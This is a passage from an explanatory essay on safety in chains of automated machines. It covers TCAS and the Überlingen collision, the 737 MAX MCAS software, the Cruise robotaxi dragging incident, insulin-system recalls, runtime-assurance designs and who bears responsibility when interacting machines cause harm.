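Before the 2002 collision, the distance between the two aircraft fell from 9.94 to 7.11 nautical miles in 14 seconds, a closing speed of about 0.2 nautical miles per second. At that speed, they were about 35 seconds from colliding when they were 7.11 nautical miles apart.

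TCAS first gives a traffic advisory, which warns the crew to look for another aircraft and get ready. If the danger persists, it gives a resolution advisory, an order such as "climb, climb". The pilots should start the manoeuvre within five seconds and normally climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute.

When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two systems exchange messages once a second. If one selects a climb, its message restricts the other to a descent. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher identification number switches. Robotaxis from rival companies have no agreed tie-breaker for narrow streets.

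The two TCAS units coordinate their orders without involving a person, but the pilots then disconnect the autopilot and carry out the orders by hand. This reverses the roles in most automation, where a person decides and a machine does the work. The coordination holds only if both crews follow their orders.

### The collision over Überlingen

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the accident from flight recorders, radar and radio recordings. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people aboard, and a Boeing 757 cargo plane was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. Both were at 36,000 feet, and their paths crossed near the German town of Überlingen.

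A Swiss company controlled that airspace from Zurich. A controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. The controller was also guiding a delayed Airbus towards a nearby airport. Maintenance had disabled the direct phone lines to other control centres and a visual warning of conflicts between aircraft. The controller didn't know that the warning was off. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the danger about two minutes before the collision but couldn't get through by phone.

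| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Level flight | Controller begins telling the crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders a descent, and the pilot soon obeys | TCAS orders a climb as the crew starts to descend |
| 29 | Descending | Controller repeats the instruction, and the crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | TCAS orders a faster descent | Descending |
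| 13 | Crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller doesn't notice | Descending |
| 8 | Descending | TCAS orders a faster climb |

In the Tupolev's cockpit, a copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. After seeing the Tupolev begin to descend, the controller believed the danger had passed and turned back to the Airbus. The Tupolev and the other aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

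### Why half an agreement was worse than none

Simulations by Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, showed that the aircraft would have passed each other safely if both crews had followed TCAS accurately. The BFU also concluded that the controller's instruction, although late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted.

A simplified calculation shows why it can be more dangerous for only one crew to obey TCAS than for neither aircraft to have it. An aircraft that climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute for 30 seconds moves 750 feet. If the Boeing and the Tupolev start at the same altitude and both crews obey TCAS, one climbs and the other descends, so they end up about 1,500 feet apart. If neither aircraft has TCAS and only the Tupolev descends, they end up about 750 feet apart. But if the Boeing's crew obeys TCAS while the Tupolev's crew obeys the controller,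 both descend and stay at the same altitude. In the real accident, both descended about 1,100 feet, and eight seconds before the collision their altitudes differed by less than 100 feet.

TCAS chose the Boeing's descent on the assumption that the Tupolev would not descend too. The Tupolev did descend, so when the Boeing's crew followed the order to descend faster, they reduced the gap between the aircraft.

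TCAS could reverse its orders, but the version aboard required, among other conditions, that the aircraft that had been higher was now more than 100 feet below the other. These two were descending almost level with each other. Engineers had developed a change to this logic before the accident. In Eurocontrol's simulation, the changed version reversed the orders, and the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had responded. A new TCAS standard in 2008 allowed more reversals. The machines' coordinated orders were therefore sound if both crews followed them, but the system recovered poorly when one crew didn't.

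### A clearer rule

The BFU put part of the blame on contradictory rules. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order, but it also described looking out of the cockpit and obeying the controller as the most important means of avoiding a collision. ICAO's procedures left pilots free to use their best judgement.

ICAO (2002) quoted clearer guidance from its own 1997 training material, which told pilots to follow TCAS if its instructions conflicted with a controller's. It also quoted a procedure that bars controllers from changing an aircraft's path once the pilot reports a TCAS manoeuvre. That procedure depends on the controller hearing the report, and the controller in Zurich didn't hear it.

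ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes an earlier near-collision over Japan, in January 2001, that injured passengers and crew. As in the Überlingen collision, a controller's instruction conflicted with TCAS, and pilots flew the opposite way to TCAS's order. The investigation report on the Japanese case is dated 12 July 2002, 11 days after the Überlingen collision.

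ICAO wrote to governments that August and amended its procedures in 2003. The new wording (ICAO, 2003) requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Warnings that the aircraft is about to stall or hit the ground still take precedence over TCAS. National rules such as the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now contain the same duty, and the Swiss aviation office repeated it in *Resolution advisories* (FOCA, 2025).

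The BFU accepted that pilots should in principle have the final decision, but argued that a pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". This is a good argument for obeying TCAS, because on a dark night, with half a minute left, neither crew could judge the other's path by eye, and the controller's radar picture updated only every 12 seconds. The argument doesn't extend to machines that have worse information than the pilot.

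### Software that pushed the nose down

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could lower the aircraft's nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail. It did this when a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Two of these airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, and all 346 people aboard died. The sensor, computer and tail all belonged to one aircraft, so this was only loosely a case of machines directing other machines, but MCAS could act on the sensor's signal without a person's approval.

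The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, describes how the software failed. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. If that sensor kept giving a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilot could move the stabiliser back with an electric switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

Each push moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. If each push moved it two units and the pilot restored one and a half before releasing the switch, it would be three units out of position after six rounds. Eventually the crews could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

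An alert that the two sensors disagreed could have helped, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional display. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority party's staff on the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that pilots lacked information about MCAS. It also criticised Boeing for faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond, and the FAA for weak oversight.

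Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in the first crash, including reliance on one sensor, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that they also cited a lack of proper pilot training. Better training might well have helped but would have been a weak safeguard by itself, because the crews had to diagnose a confusing fault while the software kept acting. The FAA decided that safety after such a failure must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

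Boeing changed MCAS to use both sensors and to push the nose down only once for each high reading. It also made the disagreement alert standard and limited the push so that pilots can always control the aircraft with the column.

### What made TCAS worth obeying

| | TCAS | MCAS before the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Distance measured by radio, and altitude from both aircraft | One angle-of-attack sensor |
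| Testing | Trials on airline flights in several countries, followed by revisions | Approval that rested partly on faulty assumptions about pilots |
| Training | Crews learn what each order means and how to respond | Crews were uninformed about it |
| Way out | Pilots fly the manoeuvre and can refuse if it would endanger the aircraft | The software acted again after pilots countered it |

These differences are matters of degree. TCAS depends on the altitude that the other aircraft reports, so a faulty altimeter on that aircraft could mislead both systems. Its logic for reversing orders had a weakness that remained after years of trials. The Boeing's pilots had practised in a flight simulator, but the TCAS course that the Tupolev's pilots had passed included no simulator training.

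The way out is probably the most important of the four, because it can help with faults the designers didn't foresee. But an unrestricted way out can be dangerous, as when the Tupolev's crew used theirs to do the opposite of what TCAS had ordered. The 2003 rule sensibly narrows it. A crew that can't safely follow an order to climb may stay level but not descend. Staying level still leaves room for the other aircraft's manoeuvre to work.

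### Who should have the last word?

In a 2025 paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents should not be fully autonomous, because the risks to people grow as they hand more control to a machine. The 737 MAX case supports this view, since the pilots were right to fight the software and needed more power to overrule it. Leaving the final decision to people makes work slower and more expensive. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each, checking them takes an hour and 40 minutes. Because of approval fatigue, these checks may add less safety than they seem to.

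Wanting pilots to obey TCAS is consistent with wanting a person to be able to overrule an AI agent. Überlingen is an obvious objection to letting people overrule machines, because the Tupolev's captain could overrule TCAS and did. But TCAS can only give a short list of orders about climbing and descending, and engineers can test them by simulating a huge number of encounters. Nobody can check an AI agent's possible actions as thoroughly.

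Live human control may make fast or very fine work less safe. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter from a professional society for specialists in medical regulation, argues that a machine-learning robot for eye surgery may need to work with the person out of the loop, because the surgeon has a limited ability to sense what is happening and decide in time. People would oversee the robot continuously and review results afterwards, for single patients and for groups.

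Under this approach, the surgeon has to give up the final decision during the operation, and the patient has to accept that nobody may be able to stop a mistake in time. A later review protects future patients but can be slow to find rare errors. If a robot causes serious harm once in 1,000 operations and a hospital performs 200 a year, the hospital will see about one case every five years. Hospitals would have to pool their records to notice a pattern. The chapter presents an argument, not results from operations.

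Hancock, by contrast, argues that people are losing control mainly because of cost. An employer who wants a job done cheaply has little reason to care whether a person or a machine does it. In his account, people have moved from operating machines to supervising them from a distance, and will next lose access to the controls. Workplaces also change to suit machines, which makes it harder for people to return. Hancock points to mines without miners and dairy farms without farmers, and notes that nobody voted on them. He presents his argument as a deliberate provocation and doubts that the change will be good for people in the long run. His prediction that people will lose nearly all work is far more speculative than his account of the incentives. But if he is right about the incentives, companies may remove people from a chain to save money before anyone has shown that doing so is safer.

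The remaining position is to limit where such machines run until there is evidence that they are safe, as California has done with driverless tractors. The FAA did something similar when it grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019. Twenty months later, after more than 60,000 hours of work, it published its case for letting the aircraft fly again. Restrictions like these cost money, delay any benefits, and leave people exposed to the dangers of the older method, such as tractors that roll over on their drivers.

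Restrictions can also prevent the experience that would justify lifting them, as California's growers complained. TCAS avoided this problem because airlines could try it on ordinary flights while pilots and controllers still did their usual jobs. Its developers used false alarms in real traffic to revise the system.

Some people who bear the remaining risk can avoid it more easily than others. A patient can refuse a robot before the operation, and a passenger can take a taxi with a driver, but a fruit picker who objects to a driverless tractor in the next row may have to accept the risk or leave the job.

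### Do pilots obey TCAS?

Pilots have one of the clearest instructions to give way to a machine, but many don't carry it out correctly. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* describes a Eurocontrol study of radar data covering nine million flight hours. Pilots followed only 38 per cent of resolution advisories, and either didn't follow or flew opposite to 58 per cent. They did much better 12 seconds after the advisory began, but were still flying almost a third incorrectly.

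*TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), puts the share of manoeuvres opposite to the advisory in the same study at 34 per cent across all types of advisory. FlightGlobal reports that, for orders to climb or descend, 22 per cent of reactions were opposite and about half the pilots did not climb or descend fast enough.

A slow response is much less dangerous than an opposite one, so the 38 per cent figure overstates the problem. Radar also doesn't show why crews responded as they did, and some may have had a good reason. Eurocontrol acknowledged that the study was "not well placed" to determine directly whether the incorrect responses had reduced safety. Even so, an agreement between two aircraft needs both crews to follow it. If each crew responds correctly 38 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both do so in only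 about 14 per cent of encounters.

IFATCA recommends regular training for pilots and controllers. This seems right, because a pilot may go for years without receiving a resolution advisory. According to their airline, the Tupolev's pilots had never had one before that night.

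## How can a chain be built so that people can stop and correct it?

A pilot who distrusts a TCAS order can fly the aircraft by hand. In many other chains nobody can take over in time, so people can stop or correct the machines only if designers have prepared for it. The driverless grain cart from the second section is a useful example because it involves two heavy machines, a radio link and possibly people on foot nearby.

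### Finding the dangerous commands

Designers have to know what to prevent before they choose safeguards. One way to work this out is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a property of the whole system, as Leveson does. *STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024) explains the method step by step, using an autonomous work machine as the example.

The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as a death, and then the hazards that could lead to them. The University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* does this for autonomous machines on a work site. The hazards it lists include a machine that gets too close to people and one that people can't adequately slow down or stop. The team then draws a diagram of who or what commands each machine, and asks how each command could cause a hazard. The table shows how the combine driver's command that calls the cart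 could cause one.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The driver doesn't send it when needed | The combine's tank overflows |
| The driver sends it in an unsafe situation | A worker is kneeling beside the parked cart |
| The driver sends it too early or too late | The cart arrives as the combine turns across its path |
| It stays in force too long | The cart keeps following the combine after unloading |

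The case of the kneeling worker is the most serious, and it can happen when both machines are working properly, so an engineer who looked only for broken parts would miss it. The driver may be half a kilometre away and unable to see the cart. Once the team has identified the danger, it could require the cart to stay still until its own sensors have checked the ground around it.

Engineers have tried STPA on similar machines. *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) compared it with an older method. The University of Queensland's *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining* assessed it alongside three other methods on automated and remote-controlled mining operations. The analysis depends on an accurate diagram, so if a farmer adds a second cart, somebody has to update the diagram and repeat the analysis.

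### Keeping machines slow and apart

The simplest protection is to give a disturbance less speed and more room. A machine's stopping distance is:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

Suppose a loaded cart reacts in half a second and brakes at one metre per second squared. At two metres per second (7.2 km/h), it needs three metres to stop. At half that speed, it needs one metre. These distances depend on the assumed figures. If wet ground halves the braking rate, the cart needs five metres to stop from the higher speed.

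Fences remove the need to detect people. Heikkilä and colleagues note that container terminals have kept automated machines away from other traffic and from workers on foot. This works until someone has to go in to repair a machine. A fence also can't separate a combine from a cart that has to drive beside it. A pause, like the one that steadied the E-mini market in 2010, gives people time to respond, but it suits only machines that can safely wait.

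All these limits cost money. A combine at half speed takes twice as long to harvest a field, so a farmer who expects rain will want to raise the speed limit.

### What each machine must guarantee

Where machines have to work close together, designers can write down what each may assume about the other and what it must guarantee in return, which engineers call a contract. A tractor's TIM certificate shows that it is approved, while a contract can also cover how well the tractor can currently brake or steer.

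Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, describe contracts that machines check while they run. In their example, a company is developing a round baler that will control tractors from other makers. The company knows the format of the messages but not how safely each tractor will carry them out. It lists the dangers of the whole job, such as a tractor that accelerates unexpectedly, and turns the ones the baler can't prevent into requirements for the tractor. In the field, the tractor and any added sensors report which guarantees they can currently give. The baler's program then works out what is safe and may lower the maximum speed.

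Schneider and colleagues stress that machines that are safe on their own aren't automatically safe together. They propose giving one party, in this case the baler's maker, responsibility for the whole job while the machines work together. They assume that manufacturers have agreed to this, whereas AEF's guidelines leave each manufacturer responsible for its own product.

A simple contract for the combine and the cart might look like this:

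| | Combine | Cart |
|---|---|---|
| May assume | The cart stays within a metre of its place under the spout | The combine won't turn towards it until the two are clear of each other |
| Must guarantee | It sends its speed and position ten times a second, and stops the grain if replies end | It answers each message, detects a person three metres ahead, and brakes in a straight line if messages end |

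Suppose the radio fails while both machines are moving at 7.2 km/h. After half a second without a message, the combine stops the grain and the cart starts to brake. The cart comes to rest two seconds later, three metres from where it received the last message. The combine has travelled five metres since that message and is now two metres ahead.

The cart is already a metre out of place 1.4 seconds after it starts to brake, so the spout has to empty by then. If emptying takes three seconds, grain will fall on the ground, and the designers can calculate this in advance. Spilling grain is better than letting the cart hold its speed for two more seconds, because it would then travel another four metres without any information about what the combine was doing. When the radio link returns, the cart should stay where it is until the driver calls it again, because somebody may have walked up to it.

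The contract also sets out when the machines must slow down. If dust cuts the distance at which the cart can reliably detect a person from three metres to one, the safe speed falls to 3.6 km/h, even if the person is standing still. But a camera with a dirty lens may still report that it can detect people at three metres. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that the contracts divide unknown conditions into variants that engineers have foreseen. They have worked on the approach for more than ten years, but their paper describes a method and gives examples, without figures on accidents prevented.

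### A simple controller that takes over

A program that has learned to drive from examples may perform well but be impossible to test completely. Runtime assurance pairs it with a monitor and a much simpler backup controller. Engineers can test the simple parts thoroughly and let the complex program run only while the backup could still bring the machine to safety.

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one method, in which the monitor calculates whether the machine would stay safe if the complex controller ran for one more short interval and the backup then took over. If so, the complex controller keeps control. Otherwise, the backup takes over at once.

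The cart's backup controller might only brake in a straight line. At 7.2 km/h the cart needs three metres to stop, and it moves another 0.2 metres between checks if the monitor runs ten times a second. The backup therefore has to take over while a person is still at least 3.2 metres away.

Aircraft already use this idea. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that prevents collisions with the ground by rolling the aircraft and pulling up in a set manoeuvre. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 has a complex controller and a second controller, based on the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's limits. These examples show that the arrangement is practical, but not how many accidents it has prevented.

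The hard part is deciding where the safe range ends. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that a range that is too wide is unsafe, while one that is too narrow makes the backup take over too early. On wet ground, where the cart needs five metres to stop, a switch at 3.2 metres comes too late. If engineers use the wet-ground limit all year, the cart will brake needlessly on dry days, and its owner may try to turn the monitor off.

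The original Simplex design also protects only against faults in the complex controller, so it can fail if the monitor or backup is faulty. A shared sensor is another weakness. If both controllers depend on a camera that misses a person, neither will brake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that ordinary duplication remains vulnerable to such shared faults, and recommends using different methods or sensors.

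In a chain, a backup controller can also disrupt the next machine. If a cart brakes by itself, it is no longer under the spout, where the combine's program requires it to be. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) therefore combines backup controllers with contracts, so that each machine's guarantees to the others still hold after a switch to the backup.

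### When stopping or pulling over is dangerous

A backup controller has to bring the machine to a state where it can safely stay. For driverless cars, engineers call this a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term means only a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash. That stop may not be the least risky choice.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal when a human driver hit her and knocked her into the path of an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped with her underneath it less than two seconds after the impact.

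The car's software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car began its fallback, which was to pull over. It dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her body made one of the wheels slip, and the software responded by stopping the car. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

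The technical investigation that Cruise commissioned found no hardware or software failure. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not recognise that she was trapped. The car could have avoided her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Koopman based his conclusions on the company's own reports, so they are fairly strong evidence against its design.

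Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their permission to move again. Pulling over is sensible after a light knock, since another driver may hit a car that stays in the lane. But when a person has just disappeared from the sensors' view beside the car, it should wait for permission, which will usually block traffic for only a few minutes. It should wait even in an event like the San Francisco blackout, when the delay could be much longer.

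Stopping some machines is dangerous. In August 2025 the insulin pump maker Tandem Diabetes Care (2025) announced that a speaker problem in some of its pumps could trigger an error that stopped the insulin and cut the connection to the glucose sensor. ACP's *Diabetes devices recalled, generics approved* (2025) lists 700 reported adverse events and 59 injuries. A person who depends on a pump can become seriously ill within hours without insulin. Stopping the pump may have seemed cautious because a pump that can't sound an alarm is hazardous, but a steady background dose with a warning on the screen would probably have been safer for many users.

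### Stopping the whole chain

Suppose a worker presses an emergency stop on the combine and only the combine stops. The cart may keep moving for a moment until its program reacts to the combine's new speed, or for longer if the combine has also stopped sending messages. The worker may see that the combine has stopped and step in front of the cart. If the button is on the cart and stops only the cart, the combine drives on and pours grain onto the ground. A baler can be worse, because someone who presses its stop button and reaches in to clear a blockage is in great danger if the tractor's shaft is still turning.

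An emergency stop has to reach every machine that could hurt someone or that depends on the stopped machine, but the machines don't all have to stop at the same moment. For example, a button that stops a surgical robot's arms must leave the ventilator running.

A stop message can't reach a machine if the radio has failed. Designers can instead have a transmitter continually send permission to run, with each machine stopping when the permission ends. A broken radio then stops the chain, which is usually the safer failure on a farm. But this also causes false alarms. If each of eight machines loses the signal once every ten hours, and any loss stops them all, the chain will stop about every 75 minutes. A longer delay before stopping would reduce the interruptions, but each extra second lets a machine at 7.2 km/h travel another two metres.

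### Too many combinations to test

Designers can try these measures on a particular combine and cart, but they can't try every combination a farmer might buy. With 20 tractor models and 50 implements, there are:

20 × 50 = 1,000 pairs

At one pair a day and 250 working days a year, the tests would take four years. If three software versions of each machine are in use, there are 60 versions of tractors and 150 of implements, or 9,000 pairs, which would take 36 years to test. If each pair could also carry any one of ten extra sensors, there would be 90,000 combinations. Each new version of one tractor's software would add another 150 pairs, before counting the sensors.

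As with TIM, engineers can instead test each product separately, then test the pairs that could do the most harm. Those tests should include failures, such as a lost signal or a false sensor reading. They can still miss a fault that appears only in an untested pair. ISO 18497, the safety standard for automated farm machines, was updated in 2024, but Shutske notes that such standards are voluntary.

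### Approving insulin systems part by part

The FDA, the US medical regulator, has placed more requirements on the parts of automated insulin systems. A sensor estimates the patient's glucose, dosing software calculates how much insulin to give, and a pump delivers it. The FDA used to clear pumps as stand-alone devices or approve them as part of one fixed system, but it now has a separate category for each part.

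FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) defines the sensor category, and Innolitics (2022) reproduces some of the accuracy limits. For example, when a sensor reads below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), more than 85 per cent of its readings in adults must be within 15 mg/dL of the true value, at 95 per cent confidence. A sensor that meets this limit can still sometimes give readings far from the true value, so the dosing software has to allow for these errors.

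The pump category dates from February 2019. FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) requires the pump to check the identity of a connected device, share information such as its own battery level, and keep working safely if it receives data outside the agreed limits. If the connection fails, the pump must keep treatment safe, for instance by returning to a preset rate.

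Dosing software followed in December 2019. Under FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), it may normally use only sensors and pumps from the other two categories, and it must stay safe when a connection drops or returns. Its maker must also agree with the makers of connected devices on who will report and investigate problems after the products go on sale.

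Together these rules work much like a contract. Patients still can't combine any three products they like, because the software's label must name the devices and arrangements its maker supports. This limit makes the system less flexible but considerably safer.

### Did faulty readings reach the pump?

Recalls from 2025 and 2026 show how these rules have worked in practice. In the United States, a recall can mean a software correction as well as the removal of a product. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes the clearest case of bad information reaching automated dosing. In February 2025 Tandem told affected users to turn off automatic dosing because the software could wrongly estimate how glucose had changed during a gap in the sensor data. The fault occurred when the glucose level before or after the gap was above 255 mg/dL, and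 it could lead to too much or too little insulin.

For example, if a patient's glucose falls from 300 to 240 mg/dL during a 20-minute gap, it is falling by 3 mg/dL a minute. A program that calculated a slower fall might give insulin the patient no longer needed, even though both readings were correct. The FDA's record lists only 63 pumps of this model. But these pumps still had the defect, even though the rules already required makers to show that treatment stayed safe after a lost connection.

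A second software recall, in August 2025, covered 122,958 units. According to RegDataLab (2025), Tandem pumps paired with the Dexcom G7 sensor could give an unexpected automatic dose and push the patient's glucose too low. The stated cause is the pump's software, not a false sensor reading.

FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump* (2026) covers 1,080 devices made by Beta Bionics, which had a problem in March 2026 with delayed readings from the same model of sensor. The delays could make the pump switch to dosing without sensor readings. It still gave background insulin and any meal doses the user requested, but unless the user entered a blood reading, it stopped correcting high glucose or reducing insulin when glucose was low. This fallback is much better than giving no insulin, and it is tolerable for an hour while someone replaces a sensor, but it is more dangerous for a person who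 is asleep.

The most serious harm involved Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors. In November 2025, the company announced that some of them could give falsely low readings (Abbott, 2025). The problem came from one production line, which had made about 3 million of the sensors in the United States. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* reports 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem by 7 January 2026. Abbott's November notice also reported seven deaths worldwide, none of them in the United States.

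The FDA describes harm that comes through people's decisions, such as eating too much carbohydrate or skipping insulin because a reading is low. It doesn't say whether automated dosing contributed to any of the injuries, but it could have. Abbott lists four automated insulin systems that work with its sensors, and Tandem Diabetes Care's *t:slim X2™ Insulin Pump Now Available with Abbott’s FreeStyle Libre® 3 Plus* (2025) announced a US link to the Libre 3 Plus less than four weeks before Abbott's notice. Dosing software that received a falsely low reading would probably give less insulin, the same mistake a person would make.

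A rule about out-of-range data wouldn't catch this fault, because if a patient's glucose is 180 mg/dL and the sensor reports 80, the reading still looks normal. The patient can catch the error with a blood test, but has little reason to do one until they feel ill. Approving a design also can't guarantee that every sensor the factory makes will work, and a single faulty production line can affect a very large number of patients.

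### Recording what passed between the machines

Investigators can trace a failure through a chain of machines only if each machine kept a record. The FDA requires pumps and dosing software to record commands and confirmations, malfunctions, alarms, and when connections began or ended. Pumps must also record every delivery of a drug. By comparing the pump's record with the software's, an investigator can find out whether the software never sent a command or the pump never carried it out.

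The records need a common clock. If the combine's clock is two seconds ahead of the cart's, an investigator can't tell whether the cart braked before or after the combine stopped the grain. The records also have to reach the right people. According to Koopman, Cruise's remote staff seemed to know almost immediately that the car had dragged the woman, but the company's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. Cruise then did not volunteer this to regulators.

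Shared recorders can help engineers find near misses before anyone is hurt. Suppose there is one injury for every 100 near misses. A fleet with ten near misses a month can expect an injury about every ten months, but its engineers could study ten near misses in the first month. A recorder could save the data automatically whenever a backup controller takes over or a cart stops within a metre of a person. Automatic saving would help where workers are afraid to report problems to their employer.

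Regulators would have to read the counts carefully, because a company with better sensors will record more near misses than a careless rival. A machine also can't record a close call with a person it never detected, so regulators would still need reports from people in the field.

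## Who answers when harm comes from the interaction?

Even with a complete record of what two machines did, it can be unclear who should answer for the result. Suppose a tractor is pulling a baler across a hayfield at 6 km/h. A driver sits in the cab, the baler sets the speed, and a worker is clearing fallen branches from the tractor's path. Where the hay thins out, the baler commands a speed of 12 km/h, and the tractor accelerates. The driver is looking back at the bales. The worker is 10 metres ahead and has about three seconds to get out of the way, instead of six. The tractor knocks the worker down and breaks their leg.

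Both machines are certified, and each passes every test when tested alone. The baler's maker assumed that the tractor would warn people nearby before it sped up, and the tractor's maker assumed that the baler would. AEF, the industry body behind the certificates, leaves safety to the individual manufacturers, so nobody compared the two assumptions. Somebody now has to pay for the injury, and somebody has to change the machines. These may be different people, and the person who deserves punishment, if anyone does, may be someone else again.

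### Is anyone to blame?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave this problem its usual name in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally answer for a machine because they can predict and control it. Matthias argued that a machine that learns can change its behaviour in ways neither its maker nor its operator can foresee. Blaming either would then be unfair, so society must either give up such machines or accept some harm that nobody is responsible for.

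The baler in the hayfield follows a fixed rule, and its maker can predict exactly when it will order more speed. But nobody predicted how the two machines together would behave around a person on foot. This gap is narrower than the one Matthias described, because an afternoon's test with both machines and a dummy could have revealed the danger. A chain of machines that keep learning would come closer to Matthias's case.

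Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, replies that machines such as automated cars and military robots don't act independently. They pursue goals and follow rules, but people set the goals, supervise the work, and can stop or update the machine. Nyholm compares this to a bank robbery in which a child does most of the work, but the adult who plans and supervises it is responsible. Unpredictability alone doesn't excuse people, since someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that behaves at random can still be responsible for the harm.

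If Nyholm is right, the difficult question is which person should answer. The table applies his questions to the hayfield.

| Nyholm's question | Answer in the hayfield |
|---|---|
| Who supervises and controls the machine? | The driver, although the baler sets the speed |
| Who can start it, take over or stop it? | The driver |
| Whose preferences does its driving follow? | The farmer's target for the bales, as the baler's maker programmed it |
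| Who is best placed to observe it? | The driver, when not watching the bales |
| Who understands broadly how it works? | Each maker understands its own machine, and perhaps nobody understands the pair |

Nyholm accepts that responsibility is especially hard to divide when the people involved aren't clearly working together, and that gaps in responsibility could appear if people lost control of a machine. The two manufacturers may never have spoken to each other. His reply is therefore a convincing answer to the idea that the machines acted without people, but it helps less in deciding who is responsible when several people each contributed a little.

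Nyholm also discusses what the philosopher John Danaher calls a retribution gap, in which people want to punish somebody for harm caused by a robot but nobody is a suitable target. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, whom Nyholm criticises, suggest that everyone who uses automated cars could share the cost of accidents through compulsory insurance or a tax. This would compensate victims but not satisfy people who want someone punished. It may still be the right result in the hayfield case, because each maker's assumption was mistaken but not obviously reckless, and the worker needs money for treatment more than a prosecution.

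### Control without a hand on the wheel

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for people to be properly in control of a machine. The tracking condition requires the whole system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person who understands what it can do and knows that others may hold them responsible for what it does.

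The hayfield pair fails the tracking condition. The farmer, the driver and both makers would have wanted the tractor to slow down for a person, but the baler responded only to the hay. The pair probably fails the tracing condition too. The driver knew how to cancel the automation but may not have known how sharply the baler could raise the speed, and each engineer understood only one of the machines.

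These conditions require more than a person who can press a stop button, since the driver could stop the tractor and still lacked meaningful control. They are more practical than they may look, because a machine can meet them with nobody steering it. To help with tracking, the designers could make the baler request more speed only when the tractor confirms that the way is clear. For tracing, the makers could agree that one of them will understand and answer for the combination, as Schneider and colleagues proposed for a baler's maker. The conditions don't settle who should pay when designers have failed to meet them.

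Kropp and Renner doubt that responsibility belongs to separate people or machines. They describe a boy with obsessive-compulsive disorder who is offered a wristband that monitors his heart rate and skin and alerts him when his stress rises. His therapists depend on his parents, on technicians, and on sensor processing that they only partly understand. No one in this network controls the outcome. The less its members coordinate, the less each knows about the others and the more fragmented responsibility becomes.

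The two manufacturers' unchecked assumptions illustrate that fragmentation. Kropp and Renner also distinguish accountability, which concerns who must answer for what has happened, from responsibility, which concerns who should act to bring about a good outcome. Their argument is strongest for responsibility, because it gives both manufacturers, the farmer and AEF a reason to compare assumptions before anyone is hurt. After someone is hurt, each member of the network can use the shared duty as an excuse by blaming the others. Courts can avoid this by holding several parties jointly liable and letting the victim collect from any of them.

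### The driver who absorbed the blame

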